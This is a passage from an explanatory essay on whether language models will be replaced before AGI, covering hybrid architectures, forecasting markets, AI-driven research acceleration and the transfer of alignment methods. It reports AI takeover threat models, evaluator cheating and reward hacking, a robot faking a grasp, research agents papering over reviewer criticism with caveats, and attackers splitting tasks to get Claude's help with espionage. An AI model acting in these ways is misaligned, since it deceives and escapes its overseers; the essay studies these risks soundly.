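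| RL from experience | Reward for the results of actions | AlphaZero beat the leading chess program without human games | Few real tasks have quick, clear rewards | None in Silver's plan |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Varies; AlphaGeometry's network learned from synthetic proofs | AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems | Strong language models may not need the symbolic part, except for checking | Usually central |
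| Brain-inspired model-based RL | Reward and errors in predicting what happens next | No complete system; MuZero and DreamerV3 work in games | Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm | None in Byrnes's design |
| Small recursive networks | Correct solutions to puzzles | TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters | A separate network for each type of puzzle | None |

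## Could language models be part of AGI, or invent what replaces them?

Several of these alternatives already contain a language model. AlphaGeometry used one to suggest extra points and lines, and AlphaEvolve uses several to rewrite programs. So even if language models don't become AGI by themselves, they could supply some of its abilities while other parts supply the rest, or they could do the research that leads to their successor.

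### Language models as components

A robot that clears a table has to understand the request and adjust its joints dozens of times a second. π0, a model the startup Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, divides this work between two networks. The first is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on images and text from the web before any robot data. The second, the action expert, has about 300 million parameters and started from random weights. The company then trained the two together on recordings of people operating robots.

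The vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction. The action expert draws on the result, along with the current position of the joints, to plan the next 50 movements. It starts with random numbers A in place of the movements and improves them in ten steps:

A ← A + 0.1·v(A, o).

Here o is everything the robot currently sees and senses, plus its instruction, and v is the correction the action expert computes at each step.

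The random start is useful because more than one movement often works. Suppose the people in the recordings reached around a cup on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A network that predicted their average movement would knock the cup over, for the same reason that a video model predicts a grey pixel when a leaf could blow either way. π0 goes around one side or the other, depending on the random numbers. On its faster robots, it makes 25 of the 50 movements, which takes half a second, and then looks again.

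A vision-language model can control a robot without an action expert, but slowly. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, wrote each movement as a string of tokens, and its largest version made only one to three movements a second. Physical Intelligence also tested a 470-million-parameter model that had not started from a vision-language model, and it was much worse at following instructions than one that had. Some of that difference may come from its smaller size, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the web data contributed.

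For longer jobs, another vision-language model can break "clear the table" into steps such as "pick up the napkin". The only images π0 receives are the current ones, so any record of what it has already done has to come from outside the model.

Before AlphaEvolve's language models can start rewriting, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator that scores each version. The search picks promising versions from a database of earlier programs. The database is designed to keep a variety of programs, because rewriting a mediocre one sometimes leads to a better result than rewriting the current best.

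In 2025 this method found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. In DeepMind's own tests, results got worse when the language model had to start from the same original program every time, and when only a small language model was used. So the results depend on both the search and the quality of the model's proposals.

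The evaluator is the only part AlphaEvolve can't work without, because the search needs its scores to choose among programs. This limits the method to tasks that can be scored automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list AlphaEvolve among the systems that work on such tasks. They point out that much AI research has no such score, because somebody first has to choose the hypotheses and decide what evidence would settle them.

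### Agents built around a language model

In *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, Seth Herd (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that they will. By takeover he means AI gaining control that people didn't choose to give it. He defines a language-model agent broadly, as any system that uses models trained substantially on human language, with a little or a lot of other software, including separate systems for memory and planning. Most of the composite systems people are likely to build would qualify, so his estimate is less bold than it first appears.

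Herd, an alignment researcher, expects developers to build agents that work alone for long periods and solve problems nobody anticipated, because such agents would be extremely useful. But he also imagines an agent using that same ability to keep humans from interfering with its plan.

Herd doesn't think this requires a breakthrough. Language models have trouble telling their good ideas from their bad ones, a skill Byrnes calls discernment. Herd answers that people are also fairly bad at this when they think quickly and intuitively. They compensate with slow, deliberate strategies, and he expects that training and surrounding software could teach language models similar ones.

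Another LessWrong user, Caleb Biddulph, asked Herd what an agent capable of takeover would even look like without a language model. SIMA, a DeepMind agent that learned mainly from video of games, still had to learn to follow instructions in ordinary language. SIMA's example makes it likely that a general agent would understand language, but it doesn't show that the agent would have to start with text, since it could learn language late, as one skill among many.

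*These are my reasons to worry less about loss of control* accepts that language-model agents may reach AGI but expects their intelligence to level off at about that of a smart human. If so, the agents couldn't take over by inventing radically new science. Language models have now solved open problems in mathematics that had defeated experts, which is some evidence against such a ceiling. A ceiling remains more plausible in fields where a computer can't check the answer.

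Gary Marcus thinks language models have a smaller role. He called them a dress rehearsal for AGI, meaning that they give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like. He also told Axios that "you can't really align them", because they still hallucinate, and may still do harm, when told not to. On this view, AGI will need a much stronger solution to alignment.

Marcus is right that telling a language model to do something doesn't guarantee that it will. That is a serious problem for an agent that acts on whatever its language model writes, but a much smaller one for AlphaEvolve, where a false idea usually wastes only the computation needed to reject it. An unreliable language model can still be a valuable component if another part of the system catches its mistakes.

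### Which part would hold the goals?

Aligning the language model aligns the whole system only to the extent that the language model determines what the system tries to achieve. A good way to check this is to imagine replacing each part. AlphaEvolve would still pursue the same score with a different language model, but changing the evaluator would change what it pursues. The evaluator therefore sets the goal, and a well-behaved language model offers limited protection if the evaluator is flawed.

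Suppose the model writes a program that cheats the evaluator only once in 10,000 attempts. A search that makes 100,000 independent attempts will produce at least one such program with probability

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰,

which is more than 99.99%. If cheating earns the highest score, the search will keep that program and ask the model to build on it. A rate of misbehaviour that would be reassuring in a chatbot is far too high here, because the search looks for exactly those exceptions.

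A system's goal can also be harmless because it doesn't concern the real world. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, combines a language model with reinforcement learning to search for proofs in Lean. Biddulph thinks it is unlikely to try to take over, since its goals lie entirely within the formal problem. He adds that this could change if developers mixed real-world problems into its training.

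The person or planning model that writes π0's instruction, such as "pick up the napkin", sets the robot's goal. An aligned planning model could refuse to direct the robot to hurt someone, but it couldn't prevent the action expert, which generates the robot's movements, from breaking a glass on the way to the napkin. The movements therefore need their own safety tests.

A coding agent is the most favourable case for today's alignment research, because its language model interprets the request, chooses the steps and decides when to stop, while the surrounding software mostly carries out commands. But if the agent keeps notes, a mistaken conclusion it wrote last week could change what it tries to do today, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Herd describes the language model as generating "thoughts" that other systems direct and modify, with both organizing and chaotic effects.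 He thinks it is reasonable to believe that aligning language models will help a lot with aligning agents. In 2025 he was surprised by how little research addressed the problems that the other parts add.

Developers can also check what the whole system does. At Anthropic, a monitor examines every action by the company's research and engineering agents before it takes effect, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. The number blocked doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through, but developers can use this kind of check without knowing which part of the system caused the problem.

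Today's alignment methods would help least with a system like the one Byrnes expects, in which a separate value function scores every plan. Its developers might attach a language model to answer factual questions. The model's answers could mislead the system, but training the model to be kind and honest would hardly affect which outcomes the value function rated highly.

### Could language models find their own successor?

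Language models might discover how to build AGI even if they lack some of the abilities it requires. In a reply to Herd, Vladimir Nesov suggests that reliable agents without important new ideas could keep improving AI with established engineering methods until the improved systems could have such ideas. He adds that this might not matter much, because human-led research could still be faster, with progress depending mostly on the supply of computing power.

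AI companies now publish some evidence about how far this has gone. Anthropic rates its AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% by August, and none has reached AL5.

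The rise is too large to dismiss, but Anthropic measured it from its own Slack messages and other internal records, and used AI to help make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company itself acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure speed, because a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and still wait just as long for the difficult ones.

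#### How much faster is research?

Anthropic at first found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced a newer estimate after working inside the company for 11 weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

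METR's estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

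METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the current pace is twice the old one and the contributions add up, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

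Others can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of the data.

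Anthropic's employees think they have sped up far more than the company has. Users of its best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they could be consistent with a twofold acceleration. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

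1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If AI does part of the work 12 times faster (s = 12), that part must have taken up about 55% of the original time (f = 0.55) for the overall speed-up to be 2. Even if AI did that part instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over the remaining 45%, which could include waiting for experiments and deciding which ones are worth running.

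AI's help with research is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share was 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI's progress on real research work is much slower than benchmark trends predict.

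#### Open-ended questions

Finding a successor to language models would take more than completing tasks that somebody else has defined. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of research in July 2026 with questions from two papers that weren't yet public. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and extra computing power for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

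Both rejected them, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither changed its basic approach afterward. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

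The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. Those systems never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents responded by adding caveats. This is worse than failing to notice a problem, and it is some evidence against Herd's hope that a deliberate review procedure will make up for poor discernment.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Developers have since released stronger models, so the result describes mid-2026 better than the present.

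Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them 15 months later. Each result in that test has a right answer, and the agent is given the original code and data. A researcher looking for a new kind of AI has neither, and may need to abandon several promising directions before finding one that works.

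#### One more research tool?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes responds to the inventor view by predicting that language models will help researchers find the new paradigm only in the way that Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, already do. This comparison already understates what language models can do, because nobody could give PyTorch a research question and get back a finished set of experiments. Byrnes has a stronger case on the discovery itself. METR measured how much language models help people improve language models, which is weak evidence of whether the models could recognize a different and better method.

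A shortage of computing power could also slow the search. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a speed-up of about two without a matching increase in compute rules out the strongest claims that experiments are the bottleneck. He thinks experiments could still become a bottleneck later, and that some new algorithms may show their value only in very large training runs. A laboratory can run few of those, however many agents it has.

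If Byrnes is right that the missing algorithm could run on a single gaming GPU, this obstacle mostly disappears. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August, and that many could test a great many small designs. The main difficulty would then be recognizing the right algorithm, since an early version of it might look no better than thousands of wrong ones.

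## How likely is a change before AGI?

A better algorithm would matter for the first AGI only if somebody found it and built a leading system on it before language models reached AGI. Forecasters' estimates for parts of this question range from a 2% chance to well over half, depending on what they count as a change and how far ahead they look.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

In 2022 Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in the five years since Google introduced them. He concluded that nothing important about the core design had changed, and that progress had come from data, pretraining and extensions. That led to his bet with Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard. According to the terms quoted on Manifold, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language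 processing on 1 January 2027.

Rush told Chris Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that he expected to lose his bet. He thought that long planning and chips built for transformers would keep companies from making major changes even if a better design existed. He bet anyway, partly because S4, an early state space model, interested him, and partly because he wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still come up with something radically new. Some large models have since used state space layers, but only alongside attention.

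On Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without staking money, the users will_aldred and elifland turned the bet into a forecasting question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...* (2024). Traders on Manifold have also bet on the outcome.

| Site | Date | Chance that transformers still lead on 1 January 2027 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
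| Metaculus | September 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

These figures should rise over time, because a challenger has less time to appear. If the risk is the same every month, a 72% chance of surviving the 27 months from October 2024 becomes 0.72^(15/27), or about 83%, for the 15 months from October 2025. The Metaculus forecasters went well above 83%, but there were so few of them that three newcomers could account for much of the last jump.

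By the same calculation, Manifold's 56% should have risen to about 75% by April 2026. It rose only to 64%, so allowing for the time that had passed, traders had become somewhat less confident in transformers. During those months, Alibaba moved its main Qwen models to a hybrid design.

One trader on Manifold gave up a bet against transformers because he or she now expects researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better training by reinforcement learning (RL). That shift could matter more for alignment than a new type of layer, but it wouldn't affect the wager.

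### Do hybrids explain the gap?

In August and September 2025, the two sites were 34 points apart on the same bet. Hybrids could explain the gap, because a trader who expects the best model to be a hybrid has to guess how Rush and Frankle would classify it.

Hybrids may well be the best models, not only the cheapest to run. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) reports that they can beat pure transformers both in prediction error and in later evaluations. In theory, their recurrent layers also make up for transformers' weakness at tracking a changing situation. Ai2 examined which tokens its open model Olmo Hybrid predicts better than a transformer does. The hybrid's advantage was largest on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on words that depend on following the situation, such as a pronoun that could refer to several people. The advantage almost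 disappeared when the text repeated an earlier phrase word for word, which is where attention is strongest.

The little that is known of Rush's views suggests he would be lenient. A trader on Manifold who asked him about mixture-of-experts models reported that they count as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. When Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush wasn't sure how to classify one made mostly of attention layers, and said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. Potts joked that Rush might lose the bet by being too generous. A model with one attention layer in four is a harder case than either.

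The wording of the questions makes the gap more puzzling. Metaculus asks about "transformer models" and Manifold about a "Transformer-like" model. Manifold's looser wording should make a yes more likely, but its figure was lower.

Another market, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, has an explicit rule for modified designs. Any model still recognizable as a modified transformer counts as a yes. A no requires a change at least as large as the one from recurrent networks to transformers, and the market's creator resolves close calls as yes. In December 2025 its 70 traders put the chance of a yes at 97%. The market was due to close on 2 January, so there was hardly time for anything to replace the transformer under any rule, and the high figure is little evidence that the treatment of hybrids makes a big difference.

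Hybrids probably explain part of the gap, but nobody can tell from these figures how much. The betting itself may also contribute, because a trader who thinks 64% is too low has to tie up play money for months to make a modest profit, and many won't bother.

If the winning model is a closed one, Rush and Frankle may also have to settle the bet without knowing what layers it uses.

### Forecasts about AGI itself

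A bet that ends in January 2027 is weak evidence about AGI unless AGI is very close. Traders on Manifold put the chance that the first AGI will be a transformer at 51% on 1 February 2026 and 44% on 23 February. The market is void if nobody has built AGI by 2049, so these chances are conditional on AGI arriving before then.

How hybrids are counted matters much more here, because an AGI built like Nemotron 3 Ultra would count as a no even though it would still be a language model. The 56% chance of a no therefore covers both the possibility that language models get new layers and the possibility that something else replaces them.

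Manifold's market on whether transformers are "the last technology to do all of ML" separates these futures better. Its creator was prompted by Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and who said on leaving the company that transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last such technology. In May 2026 traders on Manifold divided the possibilities as follows:

| What AGI will need | Chance |
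|---|---|
| Transformers alone, which scale best | 7% |
| Breakthroughs that add to transformers | 50% |
| Another kind of large foundation model, such as Mamba or a diffusion model | 5% |
| A paradigm shift, such as JEPA | 38% |

On these numbers Tworek is almost certainly right, but the first AGI would still have a 62% chance of being a large foundation model of some kind. The remaining 38% is the closest we have to an estimate of the chance that something replaces language models, but it comes from only nine traders.

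Two other small markets, both on Manifold, fit the same pattern. In October 2025, ten traders gave a 63% chance that the most capable public multimodal model at the end of 2027 would have a transformer-like design. In February 2026, eight traders gave a 31% chance that the first robotic AGI would have such a design. People seem to trust the transformer less the further ahead they look and the more physical the work is, though with so few traders a single large bet could change either figure.

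### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the most widely quoted survey in March 2025, with a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). According to van der Weij's summary, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI.

This question is about scaling, so a respondent who expects AGI to be a language model with one new mechanism for memory could have answered "very unlikely". The 76% is therefore compatible with almost any forecast about whether a different kind of system will replace language models. TechSpot correctly describes the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models, but The Decoder presents it as scepticism about language models, without distinguishing the two.

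The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. More than half were in North America. Respondents could skip topics. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 opinions.

Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% said at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Gemini's olympiad result a few months later needed no symbolic engine. That is a reason to give less weight to this group's doubts about neural networks, although olympiad problems are only one kind of reasoning.

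Demis Hassabis put the odds at about 50-50 that existing techniques could reach AGI with incremental improvements, rather than "one or two big ideas" still being missing. Speaking on Y Combinator's *How to Build the Future* on 29 April 2026, he said he was "pretty sure" that large-scale pretraining, RL from human feedback and chain of thought would be part of AGI's final architecture.

His list of unsolved problems includes continual learning, long-term reasoning, parts of memory, and consistency. For example, a context window of a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video, so an assistant meant to understand a month of someone's life can't simply store everything it sees. He also wants a system that could invent Go from a general description of a game that is quick to learn but takes lifetimes to master. He thinks today's systems can't do this, though he allows that the people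 using them might be at fault.

Hassabis runs a company that sells language models, so he has an interest in describing them as the foundation of AGI. His 50% is the chance that language models need a major addition. He must think they are much less likely to be replaced, since he "can't see" them turning out to be a dead end. He also expects AGI around 2030, which leaves little time for another kind of system to catch up.

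Steven Byrnes does expect a replacement, in something like 5 to 25 years. That range includes Hassabis's date for AGI, but its upper end would give language models two more decades to reach AGI first.

### Estimating from the transformer's age

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander tries to estimate when the new idea will arrive without knowing what it will be. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. He counts nine years since the transformer, so he expects about nine more until an advance of equal importance.

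The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose an idea leads its field for T years in total and has led for a years so far. If today is a random moment in that period, the fraction a/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The idea loses its lead within t more years if T is at most a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of this is

1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t).

With a = 9, the chance of an equal advance is 3/12, or 25%, within 3 years, 50% within 9 years and 73% within 24. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He points out that people who expect language models to become AGI think it will happen at roughly that time. Someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm therefore can't conclude that it is far away.

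The chance of a change before AGI also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2035 or 2050, the chance that the new idea comes first is the average of 25%, 50% and 73%, or 49%.

An invention also takes time to produce a leading system. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. With the same lag, an idea would have to appear by 2024 to dominate by 2029, so the chance of a newer idea dominating by then falls to zero.

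| AGI arrives in | No lag | Two-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 2035 | 50% | 44% | 31% |
| 2050 | 73% | 71% | 68% |
| Average | 49% | 42% | 33% |

Alexander expects a short lag. He says most of those five years went into scaling up, and that AI companies now have enough computing power to train a promising new design at full size almost immediately. This argument is convincing for a new layer or training method in a language model, but less so for a system that learns from first-person video or from its own experience. A company could reuse its chips for such a system, but it would still have to gather different data and learn how to train on it.

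The expected date of AGI affects the probability of a change more than the lag does. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive in 2029 gets a probability between 0% and 25%, and someone who expects it in 2050 gets around 70%, even if they agree about everything else.

#### Where the estimate is weak

The choice of starting event can produce almost any answer. With no lag and the same three dates for AGI, the landmarks in Alexander's essay give very different averages:

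| Starting event | Years before 2026 | Average chance of an equal advance before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers (1967) | 59 | 16% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 37% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 49% |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) | 4 | 66% |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 78% |

Small advances should be more likely than large ones. But choosing a row requires first deciding how large an advance AGI needs, which is what people disagree about.

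The transformer is also an awkward benchmark for an advance that would end the use of language models, because the recurrent networks it displaced were already language models. Another advance as important could improve language models again, in which case most of what researchers know about aligning them might still apply. The 49% is at best an estimate of the chance of an advance as important as the transformer, and the chance of one that also ends the use of language models must be lower.

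The assumption that the question is being asked at a random moment is doubtful too. People are asking about the transformer's successor in 2026 because language models have become so important, which could mean they are near their peak or have only begun. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing at an unprecedented rate and AI will soon help them. He says a growing field usually keeps the time between advances about constant, since later ideas are harder to find. But the gaps between his own dates shrink from the multi-layer perceptron onward, at 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, though his list probably includes smaller steps for recent years.

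The formula has faults, but it is a useful check on the wager. In April 2026 the wager had just over eight months left, and the formula gives about a 7% chance that someone would invent an equal of the transformer in that time. The chance that the invention would also come to lead most benchmarks by then is lower. Manifold's traders gave transformers a 36% chance of losing. Worries about how hybrids would be classified, or inattention, explain that figure better than an imminent revolution does.

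#### The two dates depend on each other

The most serious error is treating the date of AGI and the date of the new idea as independent. If AGI arrives in 2029, language models were probably good enough, so the chance that something else overtook them is much lower than 25%. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2049, language models have probably stalled, so about 70% looks too low for the chance that the eventual AGI is something else.

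A better calculation starts from whether language models can get there at all. Assume that AGI arrives eventually. Let q be the chance that language models can't become AGI, even with additions, and c the chance that a replacement overtakes them although they could have. The total chance of a replacement is

q + (1 − q)·c.

This is 37% with q = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and 73% with q = 0.7 and the same c. The value of c is probably small, because if language models can become AGI they may do so fairly soon, and the alternatives are far behind. Transformer similarly argues that as companies try to build AI that improves itself, language models become more likely to cross some threshold of general intelligence before another paradigm can pull ahead.

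The two dates are also linked because AI can do research. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that a scaled-up model might invent a way to learn continually, "because it's a researcher". Better language models would then bring both AGI and whatever replaces them closer. Marblestone doesn't expect such an invention soon, because he thinks language models will have difficulty going beyond the current paradigm.

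So the forecast depends mostly on q. The age of the transformer provides almost no evidence about q, but the arguments about continual learning, data and world models provide some evidence. They suggest that a major addition to today's models is likely, but it is much less certain that the models need to be replaced.

### Will companies wait until scaling fails?

Alexander also argues that all this matters less for predicting when AGI arrives. He says new paradigms have been useful when an old one stopped improving with more computing power. Language models still improve with scale, so leading companies won't risk a switch. If progress stalls, the companies will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and then progress will continue from the same point at the same rate. On this view, the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models can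 follow it all the way to AGI.

The first part is consistent with Rush's reasons for expecting to lose his bet. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, adds an economic reason why developers might delay continual learning. Developers now train a new model every couple of months. A business whose copy of a model had learned on the job would have to start again with each upgrade, so developers gain little from continual learning until upgrades become less frequent.

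But Alibaba and Moonshot switched to hybrid designs while scaling was still working. Hassabis says that Google DeepMind works both on extending known techniques and on finding the missing ideas, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer to study architectures. Startups such as Ineffable and AMI Labs have no language-model business to protect, so they have no reason to wait for scaling to stall. Alexander is probably right that a company won't risk its largest training run on an unproven idea, but it will pay people to look for new ideas long before it needs them.

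There is less reason to believe that progress would resume within months, because none of today's alternatives to language models is a general system that only needs more chips. A field can also wait a long time for its next landmark, as it did in the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Such a long wait is unlikely now because there are many more researchers and much more computing power.

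If scaling stops, whether progress could continue from the same point depends on what language models are missing. A language model that gained continual learning would keep everything it already knew, so developers could carry on from where scaling had stopped. A system like the one David Silver wants to build would start without any language and first have to learn much of what today's models can already do. Byrnes expects a long wait followed by a very quick rise to superintelligence. Extending the current trend is a reasonable way to predict when AGI will arrive if language models need only additions, but if they have to be replaced, progress could be much slower than the trend for years and then much faster.

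## Which alignment methods would carry over to a different system?

Most of today's alignment methods would probably still work on a language model with a better memory, but perhaps few would work on a system that learned from video or from its own experience. Whether a method carries over depends on what it requires. A behavioural test requires only a way to put the system in a situation and observe its response. A method that uses a model's activations, its temporary internal numbers, requires researchers to know where in the network to look and what the numbers mean. Monitoring a chain of thought requires reasoning in readable text, so it is the method that a change of system could most easily break.

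### The case for direct transfer

Direct transfer means applying a method or finding from language models to a different kind of system. The main argument for it is that alignment researchers study language models because those are the most capable systems available, and that many of the researchers' ideas don't involve text or attention.

In one type of experiment, for example, a team trains a model to pursue a goal that it won't admit to, and other teams who don't know the goal try to discover it. Anyone who can train a new kind of system to do specific things can repeat this experiment, and AI coding agents could do much of the work. Researchers could also reuse the environments they have used to tempt language models to cheat for reward. The results might differ, but they would already know which questions to ask and what to compare.

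A similar argument applies to interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Many of its methods break a model's activity into a large set of components, only a few of which are active at any time. Any general AI needs little of its knowledge for a given task, so this sparsity may come from the world rather than from the transformer. A few active components are also easier to study than thousands. And if different systems form similar concepts, researchers might be able to match an unfamiliar system's activations to concepts they know from language models.

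The argument depends on the successor being at least as capable as today's language models but not vastly more capable than people. It is more convincing for experimental designs than for finished tools, which may rely on a detail that nobody noticed because every language model had it.

### Tests and training

Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses one language model to hold long conversations with another and look for deception, flattery and other misbehaviour. It doesn't need access to the tested model's internals, so it would work unchanged on a Mamba model. It would also work on a system that learned mainly from experience, if that system could hold a conversation.

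V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's robot-arm system, takes its goal as a photograph, so testers can't ask it about being switched off. They would instead have to set up a scene in which the quickest way to match the photograph breaks something. They could keep the principle of giving a system an opportunity to misbehave, but they would have to rebuild every test.

Testing a language model by itself can also miss harm it does as part of a larger system. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* gives the example of a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered. The attackers divided their work into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company. A model that refuses every openly harmful request could still have helped with each step.

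#### Preferences and principles

Training on human preferences is older than chatbots. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They then trained a network, called a reward model, to give each clip a score r. For two clips A and B, it predicted that people would choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

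If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted chance that a person will choose A is 88%. Training adjusted the scores to fit people's actual choices, and reinforcement learning taught the robot to earn high scores. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons.

None of this requires language or any particular type of layer. NVIDIA used RL on chat and safety tasks to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, a hybrid model, much as other developers do with transformers. The method's main weakness also carries over. In another of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold it.

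Training on written principles depends more on language. In Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, a model criticizes its own answers against a list of principles, corrects them, and learns from the corrected answers. A system that doesn't understand text can't do this. A separate language model could read the principles and judge recordings of the system's behaviour, but it would have to recognize harm in a robot's movements or in a plan made of numbers.

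#### Flaws that researchers train in

Researchers sometimes give a model a flaw on purpose, to study the flaw and check whether their methods detect it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists use in the laboratory.

Systems that don't use language can also learn the wrong goal. In a study published in 2022, researchers trained agents to play the platform game CoinRun on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. They still played skilfully but were pursuing the wrong goal, and alignment researchers worry about a larger version of this failure in AGI.

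### Trying the tools on models without attention

*Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* warns that today's interpretability methods might not apply to other architectures. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, had already tried three of these methods on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. Their experiments are the most direct test of whether alignment tools depend on attention, though the models they tested had at most 7 billion parameters and no leading model today relies on recurrence alone.

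#### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. Paulo and colleagues studied seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They used pairs of prompts with the same two-choice question but different answers. One question was whether the model would consent to a change that made it speak in slang.

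If h is a layer's activations at the answer letter, the steering vector for a behaviour is

v = mean of h with the matching answer − mean of h with the opposite answer.

Adding a multiple of v should make the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it should make the behaviour less likely.

The largest change in probability was 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2, a transformer, but more consistently. Even these modest figures somewhat overstate the effect of steering, because Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect for each setting.

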